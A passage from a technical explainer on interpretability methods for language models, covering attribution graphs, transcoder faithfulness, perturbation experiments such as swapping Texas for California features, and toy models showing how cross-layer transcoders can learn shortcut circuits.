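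They also found that most Lorsa heads stayed inactive, which wastes most of the computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes part of this to random starting weights. An attention layer's output varies almost entirely within a lower-dimensional subspace, and starting the Lorsa heads inside that subspace sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved the reconstruction. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented a new version of their paper at a conference, reporting clean circuits in a toy transformer after replacing both its attention and MLP layers.

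OpenMOSS has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia users can generate graphs with these models for Qwen3-1.7B. A Lorsa head appears as its own node, and clicking on it lists the feature pairs that contributed most to its attention. Outside researchers can now trace attention, though Lin and colleagues give no figures for how closely the replacement matches the original model.

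Another approach changes the language model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens, then builds graphs with cross-layer transcoders. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary one to account for 90% of the attribution. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. But these graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

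### Features that matter because they are off

A graph also has no nodes for inactive features. Leaving them out keeps the graph to a manageable size but requires assuming that they played no part.

An inactive feature can still matter, as Haiku's handling of unfamiliar names shows. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that are suppressed by features for known people or for questions with known answers. Suppose one of these "can't answer" features receives +3 from features that mark a question and −4 from features for Michael Jordan. Its pre-activation is −1, so it is inactive, and the graph omits both the feature and its −4 edge. The graph may show how Haiku arrived at its answer, but not that recognising Jordan had switched off a refusal. If the question is about "Michael Batkin", a name Haiku doesn't know, the −4 is missing, so the feature becomes active and appears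 in the graph.

Leaving out silent features matters most for hallucinations. When Haiku makes up an answer about an unfamiliar person, the default graph doesn't show what kept the "can't answer" features off, which is part of the explanation.

A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it to the graph, since its incoming edges can be computed with the usual formula, but choosing one from tens of millions is hard. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looked at features active in at least one prompt. They expect such pairs to be important in much future work. Statistics on which features occur together would not replace these comparisons, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

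The method brings back the controlled comparison used in task-specific analysis. Wang and colleagues chose a corrupted sentence with unrelated names to isolate what the model does with the repeated name. Someone who compares Jordan with Batkin has likewise chosen to test familiarity, and a different comparison prompt could reveal different suppressed features. Kamath and colleagues made a similar comparison for attention, using yellow and red bananas. The rest of the graph still doesn't require a comparison, but finding a suppressed feature requires guessing what might have suppressed it.

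Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search that switches off active features one at a time and lists the inactive ones that become active. This would find the "can't answer" feature in the example above, because removing the −4 leaves +3. It would miss the feature if two separate groups each contributed −4, because removing either would leave the total at −1.

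## Testing a graph by perturbing the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which matches the original model's output but may compute it by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses about the original model, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely". To test one, they change feature A in the original model and check whether B and the probability of X change as expected from the graph. Closer agreement between the two models under such changes is stronger evidence that the replacement is mechanistically faithful, meaning that it computes its outputs by the same steps as the original.

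The original model doesn't contain the transcoder's features, so the researchers edit the MLP's output instead. They run the model on the prompt, use the transcoder's encoder to read a feature's activation, and choose a new value for it. Then they multiply the feature's decoder vector by the new value minus the old one and add the result to the real MLP output. To switch off a feature with an activation of 2, for example, they subtract twice its decoder vector. This leaves the rest of the MLP's output unchanged, including the part that the transcoder missed. Finally, they run the encoders on the altered residual stream to see how other features responded.

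### What the edges can predict

The edges are only a local description. In the toy graph from earlier, a linear calculation predicts that removing feature $s$ lowers the output $Y$ by 2.8. $Y$ actually falls by 4.0, because feature $t$ drops below its threshold and its whole contribution of 3.0 disappears.

The size of the error depends on how far the researcher pushes $s$:

| New activation of $s$ (originally 2.0) | Predicted loss in $Y$ | Actual loss in $Y$ |
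|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| −2.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

The prediction is exact until $s$ has lost five sixths of its activation, when $t$ suddenly turns off. Beyond that point, the linear prediction first underestimates the loss and later overestimates it. A real model also has inactive features that a perturbation can switch on, and the graph has no nodes for them.

None of these errors would show that the graph is unfaithful. The local replacement model has thresholds too, so it would also lose 4.0 if someone ran it again without $s$. Faithfulness concerns how closely the local replacement model matches the original. An experiment that compares edge weights with the original model's response measures any mismatch between the two models together with the edge weights' error in predicting the local replacement model's response.

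### Changing a cross-layer feature without counting it twice

A cross-layer feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues avoid the obvious method of running the model and subtracting the feature's decoder vector at every layer it writes to, because this can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a Copenhagen feature writes one unit to the MLP output at layer 1 and another at layer 2. In the original model, the second MLP may write its unit only because it reads the first. If so, when a researcher subtracts a unit at layer 1, the second MLP's output falls from 1 to 0. Subtracting a unit at layer 2 as well takes that output to −1. The residual stream has then lost three units, although the feature wrote only two. This excess can grow large over many layers.

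Their solution is constrained patching. The researcher calculates the changed MLP outputs once, from the unperturbed run, and holds the MLPs in a chosen range of layers at those values. In the example, both outputs are 0 and the stream loses two units, as it should. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs compute their outputs normally, so the researcher can see how they respond.

If the range covered every layer, the researcher would set all the MLP outputs in advance and learn nothing about how the model reacts. A range that is shorter but still too long can hide indirect effects. For example, if a feature in layer 1 excites one in layer 3, and the range runs to layer 5, the change in the layer-3 feature can't affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5.

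In the earlier acronym prompt, the "Analytics" features act mostly through "say" features in layer 13 and beyond. Suppressing "Analytics" should therefore have its full effect when the range ends before layer 13, and less effect as the range extends further and overwrites the "say" features' response.

In iterative patching, the researcher changes the first feature, then recalculates the later features in the range layer by layer and uses their new values. This captures knock-on effects within the range, at least as the replacement model computes them. But the repeated encoding and decoding adds errors that can cascade, and the perturbation is less precise. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's edges. The open library by Hanna and colleagues offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default, so two researchers can get different numbers from what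 looks like the same experiment.

### How hard to push

Setting a feature to zero often has little effect on the model's output. In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues instead multiplied each feature's activation by −1. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" this way weakened "say DA_".

Even a factor of −1 made only a minor difference when the researchers suppressed the "say _A" group, which has a single feature and acts on the output through "say DA_". They had to use −5 to get a larger effect. When they add a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often need to set it well above its typical activation.

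Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of perturbation strengths somewhat ad hoc. They suspect they have to overcompensate because a perturbation captures only part of a mechanism, even when the features play the role the graph assigns them. This is plausible, since a supernode may contain only some of the features that represent a concept, and the others still have an effect when a researcher suppresses the supernode.

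A feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so multiplying it by −5 puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. The edges describe what a feature contributed at its actual strength. An experiment at −5 can show that the feature is able to influence the output in the predicted direction, but not that it contributed the predicted amount.

### From Texas to California

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to the methods paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Like the Gemma-2-2B graph described earlier, Haiku's graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, Texas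 features combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

The researchers first suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features and the "say Austin" features after them, but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. Suppressing "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. The model's outputs were consistent with these effects. It named other state capitals when the Dallas features were suppressed, and gave completions that weren't capitals when the "say a capital" features were suppressed.

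They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated California features found using a version of the prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppression alone, because many kinds of damage could make a model stop saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state whose features the researchers had inserted. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, although some of these required a stronger intervention.

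Hanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. "Austin" had a probability of 0.441 before the change and 0.087 after it, when "Sacramento" became the most likely output at 0.303. So the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's model or its private transcoder, though it did require large changes to the features.

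The swap supports the two-step route because it shows that the state features can determine the answer when a researcher makes them strong enough. But it doesn't rule out the shortcut, or show how much of the original "Austin" answer came through Texas and how much came directly from Dallas.

### A wrong digit in 36+59

The addition example allows a more detailed prediction because the graph splits the calculation into parts. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum, which together give 95. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. On the other paths, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 activate features for sums near 92.

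Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36. The features on the last-digit path weakened, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98. When the researchers suppressed the features for approximate size instead, the size path weakened but the last-digit path did not.

Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to make too much of numerical explanations for these answers. For example, the model might have answered 98 because, with the 6 suppressed, it added 9 to itself, which gives 18 and so a last digit of 8. By that reasoning, suppressing the 9 should leave 6 plus 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91.

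The graph predicted that the last digit would change while the size of the answer would stay about the same, and this happened both times. It did not predict which wrong digit would appear. The experiments are good evidence that the model uses two separable paths, but weak evidence for any account of what it computes when one of them fails. One prompt can't show how far this account of addition extends to other sums.

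### Tests across whole graphs

Case studies check a few arrows that interested the researchers. Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. In the first, they ablated each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence score, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge did. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone.

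In the second test, the researchers ablated the earlier feature in each of many pairs and compared the change in the later feature with the earlier one's influence on it. They used constrained patching over three layers, starting at the ablated feature's layer. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. This statistic compares rankings, and it would be 1 if pairs with more influence always had larger effects. Few pairs combined a large influence with no effect, or the reverse.

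A correlation of 0.72 makes the graph a useful guide to which experiments are likely to work. But the correlation only compares rankings, so the predicted sizes could still be wrong. Because influence has no sign, the researchers used absolute values, so the test also doesn't check whether one feature raises or lowers another. They call the choice of three layers arbitrary.

The third test addresses faithfulness most directly. The researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the results at each later layer. They pushed the residual stream in a random direction, pushed it along a feature's encoder vector, or perturbed an earlier feature. With no change, the two models matched exactly because the researchers kept the error vectors and attention patterns fixed.

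One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across starting layers and kinds of change. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.8, even the best rescaling of one leaves an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ of the other's squared length. So nearly all of the error at this stage comes from the direction of the response rather than its size.

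The errors compound in later layers. The direction of the response drifts gradually, but its size can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, because it can't limit a disturbance by rescaling the residual stream as the original model does.

The largest dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of a response and clearly worse at predicting its size, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs better. Choosing a transcoder by reconstruction error alone could therefore result in a less faithful one. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine scores and lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest ones that error then grew somewhat faster.

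These results look worse than the case studies, but the two kinds of test measure different things. A case study checks whether the Texas features weaken, and a response can pass even if its direction and size are far from what was predicted. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level. They find that predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers later. The evidence is therefore weakest for some of the most interesting claims, those about planning and multi-step reasoning, because these processes depend on long chains of steps.

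### Checks that can hardly fail

A graph can also pass some of these checks without being right. If the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B. The researcher subtracts A's decoder vector from the stream and then applies B's encoder vector to the result, which repeats the calculation that produced the edge. In the toy graph, removing $s$ lowers the pre-activation of $t$ by 1.2 even if the original model never uses $s$ to compute anything.

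Ameisen and colleagues note that this agreement is guaranteed if the patching range ends at B's layer, and nearly guaranteed otherwise. If the graph has a chain from A to B to C to token X, they therefore don't count the effect on B as evidence and look at C and X instead. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the graph's predictions for C and X can fail because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the predicted effect, or because the chain doesn't exist in the original model. They give most weight to the model's actual output, which can be interpreted without the transcoder.

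On the Dallas prompt, the weakening of the Texas features after Dallas is suppressed may be partly automatic, so by this standard it is weaker evidence than the change of answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which is not automatic.

The choice of layers is a more serious problem. For each group of features they suppressed, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the output. The largest of several effects will tend to look impressive even if the typical one is small. Constrained patching requires choosing a range, and the graph can suggest a sensible one, as with "Analytics". Choosing the range from the graph before the experiment would be a stricter test than choosing it from the results. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their validation is very coarse, since they perturb several features at once and mainly check the direction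 of the effects. They write that ideally they could predict the effect of any feature on any other, at any layer.

They also froze the attention patterns during the experiments. This tests the graph fairly, because its edges don't describe where heads attend. But if suppressing Texas would normally cause some heads to attend elsewhere, the experiment prevents that change. A successful result therefore shows how the model behaves with fixed attention patterns, which may differ from how it behaves when they can change.

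Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any perturbation, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the published examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample. The success rate of the published experiments is therefore weak evidence of how often a graph for a new prompt would pass the same kind of test.

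### Swaps with matched controls

If a researcher strongly perturbs 50 features and the model's answer changes, the change might have nothing to do with what those features mean. Perturbing any 50 features that strongly might have changed the answer too, so the experiment needs a control to rule this out.

Lindsey and colleagues used a control in their study of rhyme. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the graph showed features for "rabbit" at the line break between the two. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. If the intervention had simply disrupted the model, it should have had some effect at other tokens too.

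Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, applied controls on a much larger scale. Their program labels and groups the features in a graph by fixed rules, using each feature's responses to a few related prompts. They tested the groups on Gemma-2-2B with 44,596 swaps like the one from Texas to California. In each swap, they multiplied the original entity's features by −2, amplified the new entity's features, and checked whether the new answer appeared in the model's output. They let attention change, which removes one of the objections to the earlier experiments.

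For every swap, they ran two comparisons. One used random features, equal in number and in distribution over layers but taken from outside the relevant groups. The other used the features with the most influence in each graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled ones. This is how often each method produced the new answer:

| Domain | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
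|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled features did far better in the first three domains. For the painters, the comparison with influential features covers only 56 pairs, and the difference could be due to chance.

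The labelled features had an advantage, though. Birardi and Paulo divided them into three fields, such as city, state and capital, tried all seven combinations of fields at a range of strengths, and counted the best result. They tried only three draws of random features, with the same search over strengths. With all three fields and a fixed strength of 20, the labelled features succeeded in only 31.4% of the swaps between states and 6.7% of those between books, so much of the success in the table comes from finding the right setting for each pair.

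The two random figures for the states also conflict. Birardi and Paulo report 4.6% for single random sets at the fixed strength, but 0.7% for the best of three sets after the search. The best of three can't do worse than the average of the same three, so the two figures probably come from different scoring rules. Even if 4.6% is right, three draws would give at most 13.8%, still far below 72.8%.

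A smaller experiment shows that extra attempts alone don't produce the result. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer to "Austin" for each of the other 49 states. They succeeded for 40 states with their automatic groups and for 38 with groups that a person had labelled. When they shuffled the labels of the human groups and again tried all seven combinations, they succeeded for none. With the most influential features and no labels, they succeeded for six at most. The human groups needed only about four amplified features per run, compared with nearly 100 for the automatic ones, so a person seems to pick features more efficiently.

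The best strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. At 20, the model sometimes produced fragments of computer code, and raising the strength to between 50 and 200 turned none of the 80 near misses tested into successes. The exact values may not carry over to other work. Birardi and Paulo describe adding the scaled decoder vectors to the stream at the later layers, a method that Ameisen and colleagues avoid because it causes double counting. The random features went through the same procedure, so the procedure can't explain why the two sets of features gave different results.

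Among the states, random features removed the old answer almost as often as the labelled ones (83.4% of runs against 92.8%), and in the other three domains they removed it more often. Birardi and Paulo conclude that suppressing an answer is easy but steering the model to a new one is hard. This weakens the evidence from experiments that only suppress a group of features and check whether the answer fades. The criticism may not fully apply to Anthropic's experiments, because the random runs also amplified unrelated features by a factor of 20, which could have caused much of the disruption.

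Some successful swaps don't support a claim about intermediate steps. If a researcher amplifies features that directly promote "Sacramento", the model can say "Sacramento" whether or not it normally identifies the state first. Runs that changed only the middle field, which is the state in questions about capitals and the book in questions about authors, are better evidence. At the fixed strength, these succeeded in 24.1% of swaps for states and 63.3% for books, but only 9.1% for companies and 1.1% for painters. So the two-step account has solid support in some domains and very little in others, at least with this model and transcoder.

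These controls test the labels on the groups better than they test the arrows between them. A comparable test of the arrows would recompute the correlation between influence and ablation effect using only pairs of features with no direct edge. Any effect that the graph predicted correctly would then have to pass through a third feature.

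## When the replacement reaches the same output by a different route

A transcoder can produce the right output for every MLP layer without computing it the way the model does. Similarly, two programs can sort the same list, one by swapping neighbours and the other by merging sorted halves, and you can't tell from the sorted list which program produced it. Neither training loss requires the transcoder to use the model's method, so a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee mechanistic faithfulness.

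Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers underestimated this problem when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes what a model's activity contains, so an accurate and readable one is a valid description even if it is awkward to work with. Because a transcoder replaces a computation, it can be accurate and readable but still mislead researchers by computing the same output in a different way from the model.

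Per-layer transcoders give some protection against reaching the same output by a different route. Each one replaces one MLP with a single nonlinear step, so it has to arrive at the right intermediate result after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program. Olah built a small example to show that this protection isn't complete.

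### A transcoder that memorises one input

The "model" in the example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU units per number are enough to do this exactly:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For −0.7, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. Olah trained transcoders to imitate this model on random lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoders learned the two-unit solution without any help.

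He then repeated one particular list, $p$, throughout the training data. It has a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros everywhere else. Transcoders trained on this mixture could develop a feature that adds the following to the output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. On the list $p$, the dot product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and correctly writes a 1 in each of the first three places. If only one of the three numbers is 1 and the others are 0, the dot product is 1 and the feature stays off. This one feature replaces the three that the ordinary solution needs on $p$, so it reduces the sparsity penalty. The transcoder's features for the three separate numbers also shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$.

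The original model gives $p$ no special treatment, so the new feature is unfaithful even though its output is right. It appeared when $p$ made up only 5% of the training data. Whether such features formed depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

Real training text also contains some passages many times, and language models memorise some of them. A feature for a repeated passage is faithful if the model memorised the passage and unfaithful if only the transcoder did. The texts that activate the feature could look the same in both cases.

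### Matching the Jacobian

The two networks give the same output for $p$ but respond differently when $p$ changes slightly. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the model's first three outputs become (1.1, 1, 1). The memorising feature's activation also rises to 1.1, but the feature writes to all three places, so the transcoder gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1).

The Jacobian is the matrix that records how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two Jacobians are

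$$J_{\text{model}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah's proposed cure is to add the squared difference between them to the training loss:

$$\left\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \right\|_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, which is 6 in the example. Computing full Jacobians for a large MLP would take an enormous amount of computation, so the training program can instead nudge the input in random directions and compare the two responses, which gives the same loss on average. In the toy model, training with this loss removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three separate numbers remained slightly distorted.

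However, a transcoder might exploit the training objective by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. Such features are barely active, so they incur little penalty, but they still add steep responses to the Jacobian. The tanh penalty discourages this more than an ordinary penalty on activation size does.

A perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for the concept and nine weak ones that are by-products of this sharing. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would be modelling interference as well as the concept. He presents all of this as very preliminary, like something a colleague might show at a lab meeting.

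### Jacobians in language models

Researchers can also use the Jacobian to test transcoders trained in the usual way. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, did this on Anthropic's 18-layer model and found that the match seemed to get worse as transcoders grew. This agrees with the earlier perturbation tests, in which the largest dictionaries were not the most faithful.

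The transcoder's architecture causes part of the mismatch. Each active feature reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one vector, so a transcoder with 88 active features can respond to at most 88 independent directions of change in its input, while an MLP can respond to many more.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues therefore tried replacing the MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms:

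$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\, U_t V_t\, x$$

Each unit $t$ in the mixture switches on under a condition set by $e_t$ and $b_t$, much as a feature does. When on, it applies a matrix, $U_t V_t$, to the residual stream instead of adding a fixed vector. In the runs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, each matrix could respond to between 32 and 512 directions. In the 18-layer model, these mixtures had a substantially higher Jacobian match than transcoders with the same number of active units.

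Transforms make the graph more complicated. A transform has no fixed output vector, so a second dictionary has to supply the graph's nodes, and the transforms become labels on the edges. Some of these labels made sense, but many edges ran through transforms that respond to words like "is", and their role was unclear.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that in the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's match to the MLP's Jacobian comes mostly from features that closely copy a single MLP neuron. The other features help reproduce the MLP's output but respond differently from the MLP to small changes in its input. Olah's point about interference makes this result harder to interpret. An MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a feature that copies a neuron will match part of it almost automatically, an advantage that a feature for a concept spread over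 many neurons doesn't have.

The same paper has evidence that doesn't depend on Jacobians, from comparing transcoders trained on the same MLP from different random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 30% had a close counterpart in another run. With a million features, only about 2% did, and these made up 14% of all feature activations. Each run may find a different part of what the model computes. But many of the features may reflect just one of several ways to produce the same output, in which case a graph built from another run would have different nodes.

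### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) weaken the protection that Olah describes. A CLT still has to match the output of every layer, but it can compute a late layer's output from an early layer's input. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows how the CLT can then skip a step that the model takes.

They built a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Four neurons in the first layer detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

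$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a is +1 and b is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The sum inside reaches 2 only if both pairs differ, so $i$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Every value has its own direction in the residual stream, so the true circuit is completely known. The inputs determine $e$ to $h$, which in turn determine $i$.

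Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features, and none of its second-layer features ever became active. Four of the eight each respond to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and they write the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four respond when a pair is equal and cancel the values that should be zero.

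An attribution graph from this CLT would show arrows going directly from the inputs to $i$, bypassing $e$ through $h$. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reproduced it perfectly, but their second-layer features take $e$ through $h$ as input, as the real neuron does.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

The network is small enough to count by hand how many features different solutions would need. These are the numbers of active features for three possible solutions:

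| Solution | Both pairs differ (4 inputs) | One pair differs (8 inputs) | Neither differs (4 inputs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the network's five neurons | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| A lookup table in the first layer, plus one second-layer feature | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A lookup table that writes to both layers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The lookup tables have one feature for each of the 12 inputs on which some output is nonzero. Per-layer transcoders could reach the second row but not the third, because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer. Only a CLT can save the last quarter of a feature, by leaving out the second step.

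Training did not reach this lowest-penalty solution. The trained CLT had about two active features per input, or one per layer on average, which is more than a plain copy of the neurons would need. Counting active features shows that the penalty can favour a shortcut, but it doesn't fully explain why training produced this one.

The penalty also depends on the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors, so writing to more layers raises it, but less than proportionally. If a feature writes equally strongly to nine layers, the joint length is only three times that of a single decoder vector, because it is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. For strongly active features, the tanh then removes most of the remaining difference in penalty between writing to one layer and writing to many.

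Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the decoder lengths separately for each layer, so that writing to nine layers would count nine times. A developer who tried this while training CLTs for Qwen3 commented that it barely changed how active features were distributed over the layers. This may be because the tanh would level off the larger sum too.

Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. That would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. But a feature could still skip a step within its five layers. The researchers had not tested the idea.

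### Whether unusual inputs would expose it

In an online discussion of the study, a reader suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1. A CLT that takes a different route should produce different outputs from the toy network on at least some of them.

This would work for the lookup table. Take a = 0.5, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1. In the original network, $e$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 1, so $i$ is 0.5. The nearest lookup feature is the one for (1, −1, 1, −1), which scores 4 on its own input and 3.5 on this one. If it writes a quarter of its score to each of its outputs, $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 0.875.

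One of the researchers welcomed the idea but did not accept that faithfulness is the same as giving the right answers on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their circuits would differ even though their outputs would match on every input. The reader replied that they cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

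The right standard depends on what the graph is for. Wrong predictions are the main danger for someone who wants to know how a model will behave on new text. But someone checking whether a model really performs the calculation it writes out in its answer needs to know the route, even if another route would give the same result.

The test with unusual inputs also can't show what kind of mistake a transcoder has made. A per-layer transcoder with the right two steps could also fail the test if its features respond too strongly or too weakly to inputs that fall between the values in its training data.

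Intervening between the two layers is more direct. Suppose a and c are +1 and b and d are −1, so that $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If a researcher sets $e$ to 0 after the first layer, $i$ falls to 0 in the original network. In the CLT, $i$ stays at 1 because a first-layer feature has already determined it.

### Signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 and Gemma

In a real language model the true circuit is unknown, so Lange and colleagues looked for indirect signs. They trained a CLT and a matching set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, each with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active ones. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the number stayed similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders. The researchers also trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, with one summed loss, so joint training can't explain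 the difference.

They also compared graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma-2-2B. With per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally to the output, whereas with the CLT, almost all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers. But different teams had trained the two sets of transcoders, so the cross-layer connections may not account for the whole difference. Also, a CLT that correctly merged a repeated feature into one early feature would produce the same pattern as one that skipped a real step.

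Their most detailed example is the MIT licence, a standard text for releasing software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B continues with "sell". The per-layer graph contains features that promote forms of "sell" and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. This suggests that the model relies heavily on general grammar, supplemented by memorised knowledge of the licence. The CLT graph connects the output mainly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation.

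The verb-list features aren't specific to the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers reversed these features at modest strength, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and on an invented licence it also switched to forms ending in "-ing". The CLT graph had no counterpart to these features.

The experiment shows that these directions can influence the model's grammar, which makes the CLT's account look incomplete. It doesn't show how much the model relied on those directions to complete the real licence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right and that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced a step the model doesn't take. They also note that lookup tables may be much harder to learn for language than for a network with 16 possible inputs.

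### Copenhagen and Denmark

Anthropic's researchers had already seen a possible case of this in their own graphs. For the earlier Copenhagen example, Ameisen and colleagues describe a per-layer graph in which Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another through the following layers. The CLT graph does not show any of these interactions or the chain of seven repeated features.

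Ameisen and colleagues consider the merging both useful and risky. In a long chain of near-identical features, one missing feature can stop a researcher from tracing the path further back, and merging the features avoids this. But if the reinforcement also happens in the original model, they consider the graph unfaithful for leaving it out.

Lange and colleagues distinguish repetition from real intermediate steps. If several layers only add more of the same Copenhagen signal, one feature can represent them all without losing a step. But if one layer turns Copenhagen into Denmark and a later layer uses Denmark to strengthen Copenhagen, Denmark is an intermediate result, and merging the layers hides it.

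The per-layer graph also comes from a replacement, so it can't show which of these happens in the original model. But a researcher could use it to design an experiment on the original, suppressing the Denmark direction in the middle layers and measuring the Copenhagen signal in later ones. If the signal weakened, the reinforcement would be real. If the signal didn't change, the merged feature would be a fair summary of the Copenhagen part of the path.

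### Can matching behaviour show a matching mechanism?

The difficulty with Copenhagen is one case of a more general objection. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the field's main answer to unreadable activations is to fit a replacement network and treat its features as a proxy for the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, question what such a proxy can establish. They mainly criticize a newer method that translates a model's activations into English, but they also make an argument about cross-layer transcoders.

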